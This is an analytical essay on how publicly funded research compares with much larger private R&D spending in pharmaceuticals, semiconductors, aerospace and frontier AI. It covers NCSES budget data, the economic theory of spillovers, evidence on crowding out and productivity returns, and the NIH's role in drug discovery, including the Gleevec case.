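# What public research does in industries where companies spend far more, and what carries over to frontier AI

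## The size of public and private research budgets

Public research is research that a government pays for, whether a university, a public laboratory or a company carries it out. In the early 1950s it made up more than half of all research and development (R&D) in the United States. Today companies fund about three quarters of the total, and in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and software they spend far more than the government does.

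Governments nevertheless played a large part in developing the drug, chip and aircraft industries and the internet. They paid for basic science, built equipment that many firms shared, set standards, tested products and trained people whom companies later hired. It is unclear whether any of this still works in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them), where companies spend so much more than governments. The answer depends on what governments did in the earlier industries and on whether the public share of research spending was really small at the time, which in several of them it was not.

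### Basic research, applied research and development

Most American figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), an office of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which surveys about 46,000 companies a year with the Census Bureau. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* divides R&D into three types by purpose. Basic research seeks new knowledge or understanding, with no specific, immediate commercial use in mind. Applied research aims to solve a specific problem or meet a specific commercial objective. Development uses research and practical experience to create or improve products and processes.

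*Public and Private R&D Are Complements—Not Substitutes*, a short commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses AI to illustrate the difference between basic research, applied research and development. Exploring how a computer could learn, reason or understand language is basic research. Building a practical capability such as speech recognition or translation is applied research, and turning that capability into a consumer chatbot is development.

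Listed in that order, the categories look like a pipeline, and policy makers long treated them that way. Vannevar Bush, science adviser to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, described the progression in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, and it later became known as the "linear model". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejects the model in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). He argues that engineering problems keep exposing unanswered scientific questions, so discovery now moves back and forth between fundamental and applied work. That seems right, and it means two companies could easily file the same project under different categories. The categories still matter for budgets because the kinds of work differ so much in cost.

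Public research also covers more than university research. Federal agencies committed $186.1 billion to R&D in fiscal 2023, according to NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development*. Businesses received $68.0 billion of it, more than the $45.0 billion that went to universities and colleges. The agencies kept another $43.7 billion, and $16.4 billion went to federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government.

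### Why a ratio of total budgets misleads

According to NCSES, companies carried out $722 billion of R&D in the United States in 2023 and paid for $635 billion of it themselves. Development made up 79% of the total, applied research 15% and basic research 6%. The total for 2024 was $765 billion, according to SSTI's digest *Business R&D expenditures, 2008-2024*.

Business's lead over the federal government in funding American R&D is much smaller when development is excluded. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that all R&D in 2024 received $592 billion from business and $148 billion from the federal government, in 2017 dollars, a ratio of four to one. For basic and applied research alone, NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by type of R&D and source of funds* puts 2023 funding at $153.1 billion from business and $105.7 billion from the federal government, a little under one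 and a half to one. The gap is smaller still for basic research, where Kratsios describes business as now rivalling the federal government as a funder.

So the four-to-one figure mostly measures what it costs to make products. Running a drug candidate through large clinical trials is expensive, and so is adjusting a new chip process until most of the chips work. We can't tell from either expense who produced the knowledge behind the product. The research figures are a better guide to whether public money could matter to an industry's science, and the government is still a large funder of research.

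The total is still the right number for a government that wants to build the product itself or run experiments on the same scale as the companies, because it would have to pay the full cost of development.

Companies also fund basic research, and their spending on it has grown rapidly over the past two decades. Kratsios points out that both the transistor and the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, came from corporate laboratories. But much of this money comes from drug makers, which accounted for $14.6 billion of the $36.9 billion that companies spent on basic research from their own funds in 2023. CSIS adds that private basic research tends to have a narrower focus and that companies share less of it, since they want to capture the returns, whereas publicly funded researchers generally publish their work and cover many more fields.

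### Drugs, chips and aerospace in 2023

The company-funded figures below come from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, a table from the 2023 survey. The government column shows federal money that companies in each industry received for R&D. For drugs, it also shows the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Most NIH money goes to universities, hospitals and research institutes, so it isn't counted in what drug companies received.

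| Industry (US, 2023) | R&D funded by the companies | Share of that for development | Government-funded R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | $114.2 billion | 62% | Under about $6 billion in companies; NIH budget about $47 billion |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | $46.7 billion | 90% | About $2 billion in companies, at most |
| Aerospace | $15.0 billion | 69% | About $19 billion in companies |

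The government entries for drug makers and chip makers are upper limits. NCSES puts federal funding of company R&D at $32 billion and says three industry groups received 81% of it. Drug makers are not in those groups, so they shared the remaining $6 billion or so with every other industry outside them. Chip makers are part of a wider group, computer and electronic products, which received $2 billion as a whole.

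On totals, drug companies outspent the NIH by more than two to one. Without development, their $114.2 billion shrinks to $43.0 billion, which is slightly less than the NIH budget. A second official figure points the same way: NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*, a 2024 release, puts federal funding of life-sciences research at $42 billion. The public and private budgets for research relevant to medicine are therefore about the same size, although not all life science bears on drugs. (How much NIH money lies behind a typical drug is a separate calculation.)

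Semiconductor firms spend 25.8% of their sales on R&D, a higher share than drug makers, but nearly all of it goes to development. Their basic and applied research together came to $4.8 billion. A public programme of $1 billion a year would add about 2% to the industry's total R&D but about a fifth to its basic and applied research.

In aerospace, federal funding for companies' R&D exceeded the companies' own, so companies do not outspend the government in every industry. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* lists $22.6 billion from all outside sources in 2023, which means the companies paid for about 40% of the R&D they performed. Their share was 39% in 2022, according to Gowder's *Business R&D by industry, 2018 and 2022*.

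Most of the public money for R&D in aerospace companies pays for development rather than basic science. In 2022 federal agencies paid for $18.9 billion of R&D in these companies, of which $14.7 billion was development, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the U.S. federal government*. Firms making aircraft, engines and parts, which include makers of warplanes as well as airliners, received $14.3 billion of the total, so most of it did not go to makers of missiles and spacecraft. The government is buying products in this industry as well as funding research. The aerospace estimates are rough, because more than half of the 2022 figure comes from statistical adjustment for firms that did not respond.

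The federal column has a larger uncertainty. Companies reported $32 billion of federal R&D money in 2023, but agencies recorded $68.0 billion in commitments to businesses for that fiscal year. The two counts need not match because they differ in timing and method (a commitment is not yet an expenditure), but a gap this large is a reason to treat the company survey as a low estimate of public money in industry.

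### When private spending overtook public spending

In 1953, the first year of the national series, federal R&D funding equalled 0.71% of gross domestic product and business funding 0.58%, according to NCSES. Companies carried out R&D worth 0.93% of GDP, far more than they paid for. Even if all the money from businesses and from other non-federal funders (0.03% of GDP) went to R&D in companies, the government would still have paid for about a third of that R&D. By 2023, according to companies' own reports, the government's share was about 4%.

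Business funding for research and development passed federal funding in the 1980s, according to NSF. For research alone, the lead changed later and more than once. In 1970 the federal government spent $5.6 billion on research and business spent $3.0 billion. The NCSES table, which covers only selected years before 2010, shows business slightly ahead in 1995 and clearly ahead in 2000. By 2005 the government led again, with $58.9 billion to $50.7 billion, after Congress had doubled the NIH budget. Business passed the government again in 2014, when each spent about $70 billion, and its lead has grown since.

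Individual industries do not follow the national dates.

In pharmaceuticals, the date when private research spending overtook public spending depends on what counts as public drug research. If the NIH budget is the public measure, the spending that the industry's trade association reports for its members moved ahead around the end of the 1980s. Companies had long paid for most drug development by then, so the date reflects growth in their budgets more than a shift of work from the public sector.

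There is no clear date when private spending on chip research overtook public spending. The American military and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, but R&D statistics do not count purchases, so they miss much of the early public money. By the end of the 1960s, commercial customers made up most of the market. The recent growth in R&D has certainly been private. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* shows R&D in semiconductor companies rising from $22.3 billion in 2008 to $48.1 billion in 2021. Federal money can have supplied only a very small share of it.

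The sequence of funding is easier to follow for the internet, although no budget series isolates spending on it. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the experimental network that began operating in 1969, and for much of the research on how to connect separate networks. The NSF later paid for a national backbone linking universities, and retired it in 1995 when commercial carriers took over the traffic. The government was the main funder for most of those 26 years.

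In aerospace, private R&D spending has not overtaken public spending at all, on the measure used here.

In early aerospace, early chips and the early internet, the state was the main funder, the main customer or both, so these cases do not show a small public budget steering a large private one. Pharmaceuticals since about 1990 and semiconductors in recent decades are better matches for AI, and evidence from them deserves more weight in judging what the smaller funder can achieve.

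### AI: investment, data centres and R&D

CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* makes the usual comparison for AI. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI R&D in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to one. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, proposed doubling non-defence funding every year, to $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion by fiscal 2026. Actual spending in fiscal 2025 was about a fifth of what the commission proposed for that year.

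The 33-to-one ratio has the same defect as every ratio of totals, and its two figures also measure different things. People discussing AI often use three private sums interchangeably.

- Private investment is money that investors put into companies. A company may spend it on research, but also on advertising, on answering customers' queries or on next year's rent. The sum omits what large firms such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI out of their own revenue.
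- Capital spending is what companies pay for assets that last more than a year, such as data centres and the chips inside them.
- R&D in the official sense covers salaries, materials and other running costs of research and development. It excludes the purchase of long-lived equipment but includes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment that researchers use.

Suppose an AI company raises $10 billion from investors and spends it on chips. It uses half of the chips for R&D and half to serve customers, and writes them all off evenly over five years. The statistics would include $10 billion of private investment, $10 billion of capital spending and, from the chips, $1 billion of R&D in each of the five years. Adding these figures would count the same money more than once, and comparing either the investment or the capital spending with a federal R&D budget would exaggerate the gap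 between private and public research spending.

Judging by official data, the exaggeration can be large. NCSES reports that American companies that did R&D made $910 billion of capital purchases in 2023, of which $38 billion, or 4%, was for assets used in R&D. The share is probably higher at companies that train frontier models, because training takes a large part of their compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). But most of the cost of a data centre built to serve the public would not appear in the R&D statistics.

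The survey's industry table does not list AI separately. The closest industries are software publishing, with $51.5 billion of company-funded R&D in 2023, and data processing and hosting, with $52.8 billion. Both include much besides AI, and AI companies may also be counted in other industries. Development accounted for 92% of the spending in software and 88% in hosting. If AI companies divided their R&D the same way, and if all $109 billion of AI investment had gone to R&D, which it did not, between $9 billion and $13 billion would have been basic and applied research, or three to four times the federal figure instead of 33 times. The estimate is crude, and AI R&D is harder to categorize than R&D in most fields because a large training run can be both an experiment and the manufacture of a product. Still, the estimate suggests that the public share of AI research is larger than the public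 share of AI funding.

On the other hand, private spending on AI changes faster than public spending and has grown a great deal since 2024, so the CSIS comparison is out of date. If frontier research requires experiments on very large models, a government also has to count compute as a research cost rather than a development cost. However, the federal figure leaves out defence, which has been a large source of public R&D money in other industries.

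### The White House plan of July 2026

The Kratsios report, dated 21 July 2026, is the most recent statement of American policy on public research. President Trump commissioned it in a letter modelled on the one Roosevelt sent to Bush. The report starts from the same shift in budgets. By Kratsios's figures, companies now spend around $700 billion a year on R&D, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined, while the federal portfolio is about $200 billion. Kratsios welcomes the growth of private research and keeps Bush's principle that government must support basic research, but he thinks the kind of contribution the government makes should change.

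Much of the plan concerns how agencies choose what to fund. Kratsios wants more money to follow individual scientists instead of established institutions, with portable fellowships and longer grants. Agencies would also rely less on consensus among reviewers. For example, a "golden ticket" would let one reviewer champion an ambitious proposal that the rest of the panel doubts. Other proposals would open federal laboratories to more companies, support joint research by competing firms, and expand the Genesis Mission, a programme to equip the national laboratories for science with AI. SSTI's digest describes the plan as close to an industrial policy, and Eos, a science news magazine, calls it a "seismic shift" in federal science.

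The report came with a memorandum on research priorities for fiscal 2028 from Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russ Vought. They gave agencies 90 days to submit action plans and told them to follow the guidance in their budget requests (University of Washington, 2026, *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report*).

Federal research funding is less ambitious than the plan. The administration asked Congress for $181.4 billion for R&D in fiscal 2026, 6% below the estimated 2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Congress makes the final decision. Kratsios told a House committee on 22 July 2026 that overall federal funding for scientific research would decline in 2027, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) in *Scientific American*.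 Lawmakers also pressed him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency had held up, and about a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Thousands of scientists have objected to the rule. Kratsios said it would address a decline in unconventional proposals and that NSF would still award grants on merit.

The $5 billion in Kovac's headline is to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies for research awards, specialised datasets and facilities that help scientists use AI in their own fields. It is not for research on AI itself, such as work on how models reach their answers or how to make them secure, so it should not be added to the $3.3 billion. Even if all of it were added and spent in a single year, federal non-defence AI funding would be $8.3 billion, about one thirteenth of what private investors put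 into AI in 2024.

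## Why a smaller public budget can still matter

Budget totals tell us who pays for research, but not what an extra dollar from either side would achieve. The economic case for public research is about the extra dollar. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made it in a 1959 article, and Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave it a more general form. Their argument has three premises:

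1. Firms can't capture all the gains from general knowledge, so they invest too little in it.
2. Governments can pay for it instead.
3. Firms can then use the results.

If all three hold, public research can be worth its cost even when the private budget is many times larger, because the two budgets pay for different things.

### What firms can and cannot capture

Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. A buyer who does pay can copy it cheaply and compete with the seller.

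Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow's example is a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To reward the discoverer in full, a patent system would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance. It would also have to charge any researcher who tested related metals because of the discovery, and anyone who profited from what that researcher found. No patent system goes that far, and as a result much of the benefit reaches people who did not pay for the research. Economists call such benefits spillovers.

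Firms underinvest most in basic research, since its results are mainly useful for doing more research. A firm can keep the results secret, but then nobody else can build on them and society gets less for the money. Research is also risky, and a firm can't insure against failure without weakening its own incentive to succeed.

Nelson paid more attention to the range of a firm's products. Basic research often produces unexpected results. Louis Pasteur infected some chickens with a weak strain of cholera and later reused the birds, giving them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, and he investigated why. A company with many products is more likely to profit from a surprise like this than a company with one. That may be partly why the transistor came from AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, and the transformer from Google.

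*R and D is a huge externality* raises the puzzle of why firms do so much R&D if they capture only about 2% of the benefits, the share it assumes. One answer is that 2% of a very large benefit can still exceed the cost. Another is that most company R&D is development, where patents, secrecy and a head start protect more of the gain. The first premise is therefore strong for general knowledge and weak for products. Even for general knowledge it holds only partly, since companies do pay for some basic research.

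### What governments can fund and firms can use

Arrow concluded that the government, or another body that does not need to make a profit, should finance research, but he did not assume that it would do this well. Officials can't calculate the right amount to spend and can at best compare past returns on research with returns on other investments. A government that reimburses contractors for their costs also gives them little reason to economise.

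Nelson came to think that "market failure" was too narrow an explanation for public research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of his original article but argued that universities have strengths of their own, including a habit of publishing. The public loses part of that benefit if someone can lock up the results. In 1959 Nelson had assumed that nobody could patent basic science. He later found American patents on isolated genes and purified proteins, some of which the owners had used to keep rival researchers out. (The Supreme Court ended patents on isolated natural genes in 2013.)

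Even free results are of little use to a firm that can't understand them. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that a firm's own R&D produces new knowledge and is also largely how the firm builds this ability.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey by David, Hall and Toole (1999), contains some evidence for this. In a study it describes, by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, firms that wrote a larger share of their scientific papers with academics had more productive research. The causation could run the other way, since good academics may prefer to work with good firms.

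If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a large private research budget can make public research more useful, because more people in industry can use it. Its usefulness also depends on the field. Nelson cites two surveys in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had helped them most. They mostly chose fields where researchers seek a deep understanding of practical problems. Nelson includes computer science, materials science and cancer research among these.

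### An illustration: private research of 100, public research of 3

Suppose firms in an industry spend 100 a year on research and get results worth 100, while the government spends 3 on work that helps all of them, such as a better way of measuring something. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is close to the 33-to-one comparison for AI in the previous section. If the public work makes private research 3% more productive, the firms get results worth 103 for the same 100. The extra 3 covers the public cost, and any larger improvement is a net gain.

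The break-even improvement is the public budget divided by the private budget, so it falls as the private budget grows. If companies spend 1,000 and the government spends 3, the public spending pays for itself at an improvement of only 0.3%. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) similarly emphasises how open research complements and guides companies' own R&D, more than any products it might produce directly.

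This assumes that firms would not have done the work anyway. If they would have achieved half of the improvement themselves, only the other half is due to the public research, and the total improvement has to reach 6% for that research to cover its cost. If they would have achieved all of it, the government has only saved them the expense.

This assumption is less likely to hold as private budgets grow. Suppose the largest firm does 40% of the industry's research, and a 3% improvement costs 3 to develop. If private spending totals 100, the firm spends 40, so the improvement is worth only 1.2 to it and it won't pay for the work. If the total is 1,000, the firm spends 400, the same improvement is worth 12, and it has good reason to do the work alone.

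| Private research | Improvement at which public spending of 3 breaks even | Improvement at which the largest firm would pay 3 itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75% |

The best projects for a government produce improvements between the two percentages in each row. These projects are worth more to the industry as a whole than they cost, but no single firm would gain enough to cover the cost. As private budgets grow, this range moves towards smaller improvements, and firms take over the larger ones. The range is probably wider than the table implies, because a firm may refuse to pay for work that helps its competitors just as much.

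The example also assumes that a public project improves all private research by the same percentage, no matter how much private research there is. This is plausible for a method that every laboratory uses, but less so for a project relevant to only one product or for experiments that become more expensive as the technology advances.

### Crowding out and scientists' pay

Public research "crowds out" private research if firms respond by spending less on their own research, and "crowds in" private research if they spend more. David and colleagues reviewed about thirty statistical studies from a 35-year period. The careful studies tended to find crowding in, but the reviewers called the overall findings "ambivalent" and warned against settling the question by counting studies. The studies covered different countries, industries and kinds of public money, and none was a properly controlled experiment.

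The measured effect of public funding on companies' own R&D spending depends heavily on the comparison. In a 1984 study, Frank Lichtenberg found that firms with more federal R&D money generally spent more of their own. But when he looked at changes within the same firms over time, their own spending tended to fall as federal funding rose. Firms that do a lot of research tend to win government contracts, which can make it look as though the contracts lead them to spend more. Scott Wallsten studied a federal grant programme for small businesses and concluded that the grants replaced the firms' own R&D spending almost dollar for dollar, although that result was based on only 81 observations.

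The evidence on basic research is more favourable. Two studies of American national data found that companies spent more on basic research when the federal government did, but neither fully separated this pattern from the effects of the business cycle. Later reviews of R&D subsidies also give more support than earlier ones to the view that public money increases companies' own R&D spending.

Most of the studies that David and colleagues reviewed concern contracts and grants to companies, where public money is most likely to pay for something a firm had already planned. They are weaker evidence about public research in universities and government laboratories. Private spending is also an imperfect measure of success. In the illustration above, public research can pay for itself even though firms' spending never changes. Spending may even fall for a good reason, for example because firms in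 a joint programme stop duplicating each other's work.

Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that when the government spends more on R&D, part of the money goes to raising researchers' pay, because most R&D spending goes on salaries and the number of trained researchers can't rise quickly. Using wage data from a national survey, he found large effects on pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, and calculated that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for firms that receive no public money, so they may do less of it.

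When trained researchers are scarce, extra funding may raise their salaries instead of paying for more research, which is a good reason not to judge a programme by the money it spends. The problem should ease as more people train, though that can take years. It is also less of a worry when economists measure productivity instead of research spending, because money that only raised salaries would not make the economy more productive.

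### The case for leaving research to private funders

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argues that economic growth doesn't require governments to fund science. In his 1996 book *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research*, he says that public money displaces a larger amount of private money, and that industry and philanthropy would pay for the research society needs. He has since pointed out that the federal government funded only 23% of American R&D in 1940, when the country was already the world's richest. By 1964 the federal share was 67%, but long-run growth had not accelerated.

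Kealey also denies that knowledge is cheap to copy. He cites Edwin Mansfield and colleagues' study of 48 copied products, in which copying cost on average 65% as much as the original innovation.

Nelson reviewed the book in *A Science Funding Contrarian* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997). He agreed with a good deal of it, including the claim that government programmes to develop commercial technologies had mostly been expensive failures. But he thought Kealey was badly wrong about basic science. People can use knowledge without using it up, so society loses when an owner restricts access, even if the owner could profit from it. He described business support for basic research as "limited and fragile". Large electronics companies had cut theirs over the previous 80 years, partly, he thought, because growing competition meant that more rivals could benefit from the results.

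Nelson is more convincing on general knowledge. Mansfield's figures are for finished products, and even there copiers saved about a third of the cost. The comparison of growth rates is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how fast the American economy would have grown without the extra federal money. Kealey does accept one kind of public research, the kind that challenges industry. Tobacco companies, for example, had little reason to look for a link between smoking and lung cancer.

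### Productivity after changes in federal budgets

Comparing growth before and after a budget increase can mislead, because governments may change research budgets for reasons that also affect growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to avoid this problem by reading the history of each decision. They collected the budgets that Congress approved from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the NSF, which together account for about 90% of federal R&D. They identified every year in which an agency's R&D budget rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation.

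This gave them 257 changes. From budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers, they worked out why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 that Congress had made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Congress had made the rest for other reasons, such as reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They then measured what happened to productivity over the 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, R&D and the stock market.

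Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, barely changed for several years after an increase in non-defence R&D budgets. The clear gains came after 8 to 15 years. When the increase was large enough to raise the government's R&D capital (its accumulated R&D spending, less depreciation) by 1%, productivity ended up about 0.2% higher.

Some of that gain came from the additional schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built after these increases. Excluding infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the direct effect at about 0.11%, or 0.06% for a 1% rise in non-defence R&D capital alone. Non-defence R&D capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so 1% of it is 0.039% of GDP. If that investment adds 0.06% to output each year, the annual return is roughly 150%. Their own estimates range from 140% to 210%.

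They found no clear gain from defence R&D, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. More of the money goes to development than in other public R&D, the results are often secret, and any benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy describes a study by Enrico Moretti and colleagues that did find a gain across several rich countries. In that study, a lasting 1% rise in an industry's defence R&D was associated with about 0.08% higher productivity.

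Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private R&D rose slightly after increases in non-defence budgets. This is modest evidence that public R&D funding encourages private R&D, and it suggests that most of the productivity gain came from something other than higher private R&D spending.

The main doubt about these results is that Congress may spend more when a field already looks promising. Clancy notes that American politicians learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was ahead and also that spaceflight was possible. Stock prices should reflect some, but not all, of this optimism. The study also covers only one country over about 70 years.

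Arnaud Dyèvre used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. He matched companies to federal agencies through the types of technology they patented, which gave him more than 7,000 observations. According to Clancy, a 1% increase in the government R&D relevant to a company raised its productivity by about 0.024% after five years. The agreement between two such different methods is strong evidence that public R&D affects productivity, though the exact return is much less certain.

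### Patents that the government paid for and private bodies own

In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) sorted more than seven million American patents by who paid for the research and who owned the patent. About 97% had no government involvement. The government paid for and owned another 1%. It also paid for the remaining 2%, but private bodies, often universities, owned those patents.

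They then counted the patents in each group by quarter of application, from 1950 to 2015, and compared unexpected rises and falls in these counts with later changes in the economy. The 2% accounted for about 20% of the medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP growth. Fluctuations are movements around the average, so this does not mean that these patents produced a fifth of all growth. Gazzani and colleagues call their results correlations. A scientific advance could, for instance, lead to more publicly funded patents and also raise productivity by other routes.

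Patents funded by NIH and NSF had the strongest links to later productivity, and patents funded by the Defense Department had a weaker link. The link per patent was also stronger for universities and research institutes than for companies. Both results fit Nelson and Arrow's argument, since NIH and NSF fund much of the country's general research, and universities and research institutes do much of it.

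The success of privately owned patents doesn't necessarily contradict Nelson's argument against patenting science. He worried about patents on knowledge that other researchers need, whereas many of these patents cover inventions that a company can turn into a product. Inventions with commercial promise may also be more likely to end up in private hands in the first place.

Gazzani and colleagues warn against arguing from famous cases. NSF money supported the research behind PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine. Federal money also paid for a nuclear-powered aircraft programme that ran from 1946 to 1961 and never produced a workable technology. Averages avoid this kind of selection, but they hide differences between programmes. An average return of 150% could come from 300% in half the fields and nothing in the other half. In the budget study, most of the extra non-defence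 money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, so the study is mainly evidence about space and medicine.

These results are also hard to apply to an industry where the government is a minor funder. Over the period that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, government R&D capital averaged 6.6% of GDP and business R&D capital 6.3%, so their estimates describe an economy in which the two were about equal. The estimates support the view that public research can have large spillovers, but they can't show what a government gets from spending $3 for every $100 that firms spend.

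### Five conditions for a public role in AI

Answering that question requires evidence about particular kinds of public work. Governments have done much more than fund basic research, and each kind of work could succeed or fail in AI for its own reasons. The later sections assess each kind against the same five conditions, all of which it must meet to carry over to AI.

- Cost: a government can afford the role on a realistic public budget. Writing a technical standard costs far less than training a frontier model, so a small budget rules out some roles and not others.
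- Access: public researchers can reach what they need to study. In AI this may mean a company's models, its data or enough compute to run a meaningful experiment.
- Uptake: firms use the results. They need the absorptive capacity to understand them, the legal right to use them and a reason to bother.
- Incentive gap: firms would not do the work themselves, or would do much less of it. The gap may exist because the benefits go mostly to others, or because the findings could hurt the firm's sales.
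- Timing: the results arrive while they are still useful. A lag of 8 to 15 years, as in the productivity estimates, is a serious problem if the technology changes completely in two, but a new test or a shared dataset may be useful within months.

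## Basic research and new drugs

Drugs are probably the best-measured case of public basic research, because economists can trace the links from NIH grants to approved drugs. Scientists name their grants in their papers, and companies cite papers in their patents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, publishes a list of the patents on many approved drugs.

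Public researchers and companies do different parts of drug development. Most drugs act on a "target", a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that is involved in a disease. University scientists with public grants often discover the target and work out what it does. Companies look for a chemical that acts on it, test the chemical in animals and then in people, and sell it if the FDA approves it.

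The division is not strict, because companies also pay for preclinical research (work before human trials). They spent $40 billion on it in 2022, and the NIH spent about $34 billion in 2020, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025).

### Gleevec, from 1960 to 2001

Imatinib, which the Swiss company Novartis sells as Gleevec, treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The research behind it began in 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that patients' cancer cells had an unusually short chromosome 22. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that the missing piece had changed places with a piece of chromosome 9. Researchers found in 1982 that this exchange joins two genes into one, BCR-ABL, and had shown by 1990 that the joined gene causes the disease in mice, according to the review *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*.

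In between, David Baltimore and colleagues identified the protein that the gene produces. It is a kinase, an enzyme that changes how other proteins work by attaching phosphate to them. In these patients it is overactive, so a chemical that blocked it might stop the cancer.

Many scientists doubted that such a chemical could be safe. All kinases take their phosphate from the same molecule, ATP, so a drug that stopped one kinase from using ATP might also stop many others. Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, was among the first companies to bet that a selective drug was possible, according to *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research*.

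Nicholas Lydon and Alex Matter led the company's search in the 1980s, which did not initially aim to find a leukaemia drug. *From fatal disease to functional cure* traces their starting compound to a search for chemicals that block protein kinase C, while *Exploring the chemotherapeutic potential of currently used kinase inhibitors* traces it to a search aimed at a growth-factor receptor. Brian Druker, an academic oncologist, thought chronic myeloid leukaemia was the ideal disease for testing a kinase blocker. The chemists modified the compound, assessed hundreds of variants and chose imatinib. The first trial in patients started in June 1998, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001.

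That was 41 years after the discovery of the short chromosome and 19 years after the discovery of the gene. The human trials took three of those years, less than half the average.

In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Druker said his work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. He named the discovery of BCR-ABL and general advances, such as gene cloning and methods for locating genes on chromosomes, which scientists had not developed with leukaemia in mind. The company's part was just as necessary, because knowing the cause of the disease was not enough to identify a chemical that would treat it.

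### Matching papers to drugs

A single success can't show how often public research leads to a drug. Linkage studies try to do this for many drugs at once, by tracing products or patents back through citations and acknowledgements to the grants behind them. Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, did so for 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. They worked in three steps:

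1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the name of each drug, and found 229,000 papers. They classed these as applied research.
2. They searched for the drugs' 217 known targets, and found 1.9 million papers. If a paper was about the target but did not mention the drug, they classed it as basic research.
3. They used an NIH database to find the grants behind each paper. For each paper they counted one year of the grant's funding, and they counted that year only once if it had led to several papers. They left out papers that appeared after the drug's approval.

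The NIH had funded research related to 354 of the 356 drugs. Some link to each drug was almost certain, because the average target had almost 9,000 papers and the NIH had helped to fund about a fifth of all the papers in the study. The amount of funding is more informative than the number of drugs. The NIH spent $187 billion on this research, 83% of it on basic research on the drugs' targets.

Galkina Cleary and colleagues calculated a cost per drug by starting with targets that no earlier drug had used. The NIH's basic research into each target had cost an average of $1.63 billion by the time the first drug reached the market. That figure includes a charge of 3% a year, roughly the government's borrowing cost, from when the NIH spent the money until the drug was approved.

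But later drugs often use the same target. An earlier catalogue of approved drugs averaged 2.85 drugs per target, and dividing $1.63 billion by 2.85 gives $572.2 million per drug. Galkina Cleary and colleagues then added $58.5 million for research on the drug itself and $80.6 million for NIH-funded trials of other drugs that failed. The total is $711 million of NIH money per drug, or $599 million without the 3% charge.

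### Why the NIH can look equal to industry or small

Two widely used estimates put companies' spending at $1.6 billion and $2.8 billion per approved drug. Both include the cost of failed drugs and a 10.5% yearly return that investors could have earned elsewhere. How large the NIH's contribution is relative to these figures depends on which costs are included.

| Costs included | NIH, per drug | Companies, per drug |
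|---|---|---|
| All research on a new target, charged to the first drug | $1.73 billion | $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Target research shared among 2.85 drugs | $711 million | $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Human trials only, without failed drugs or investors' returns | $49 million | $457 million to $499 million |

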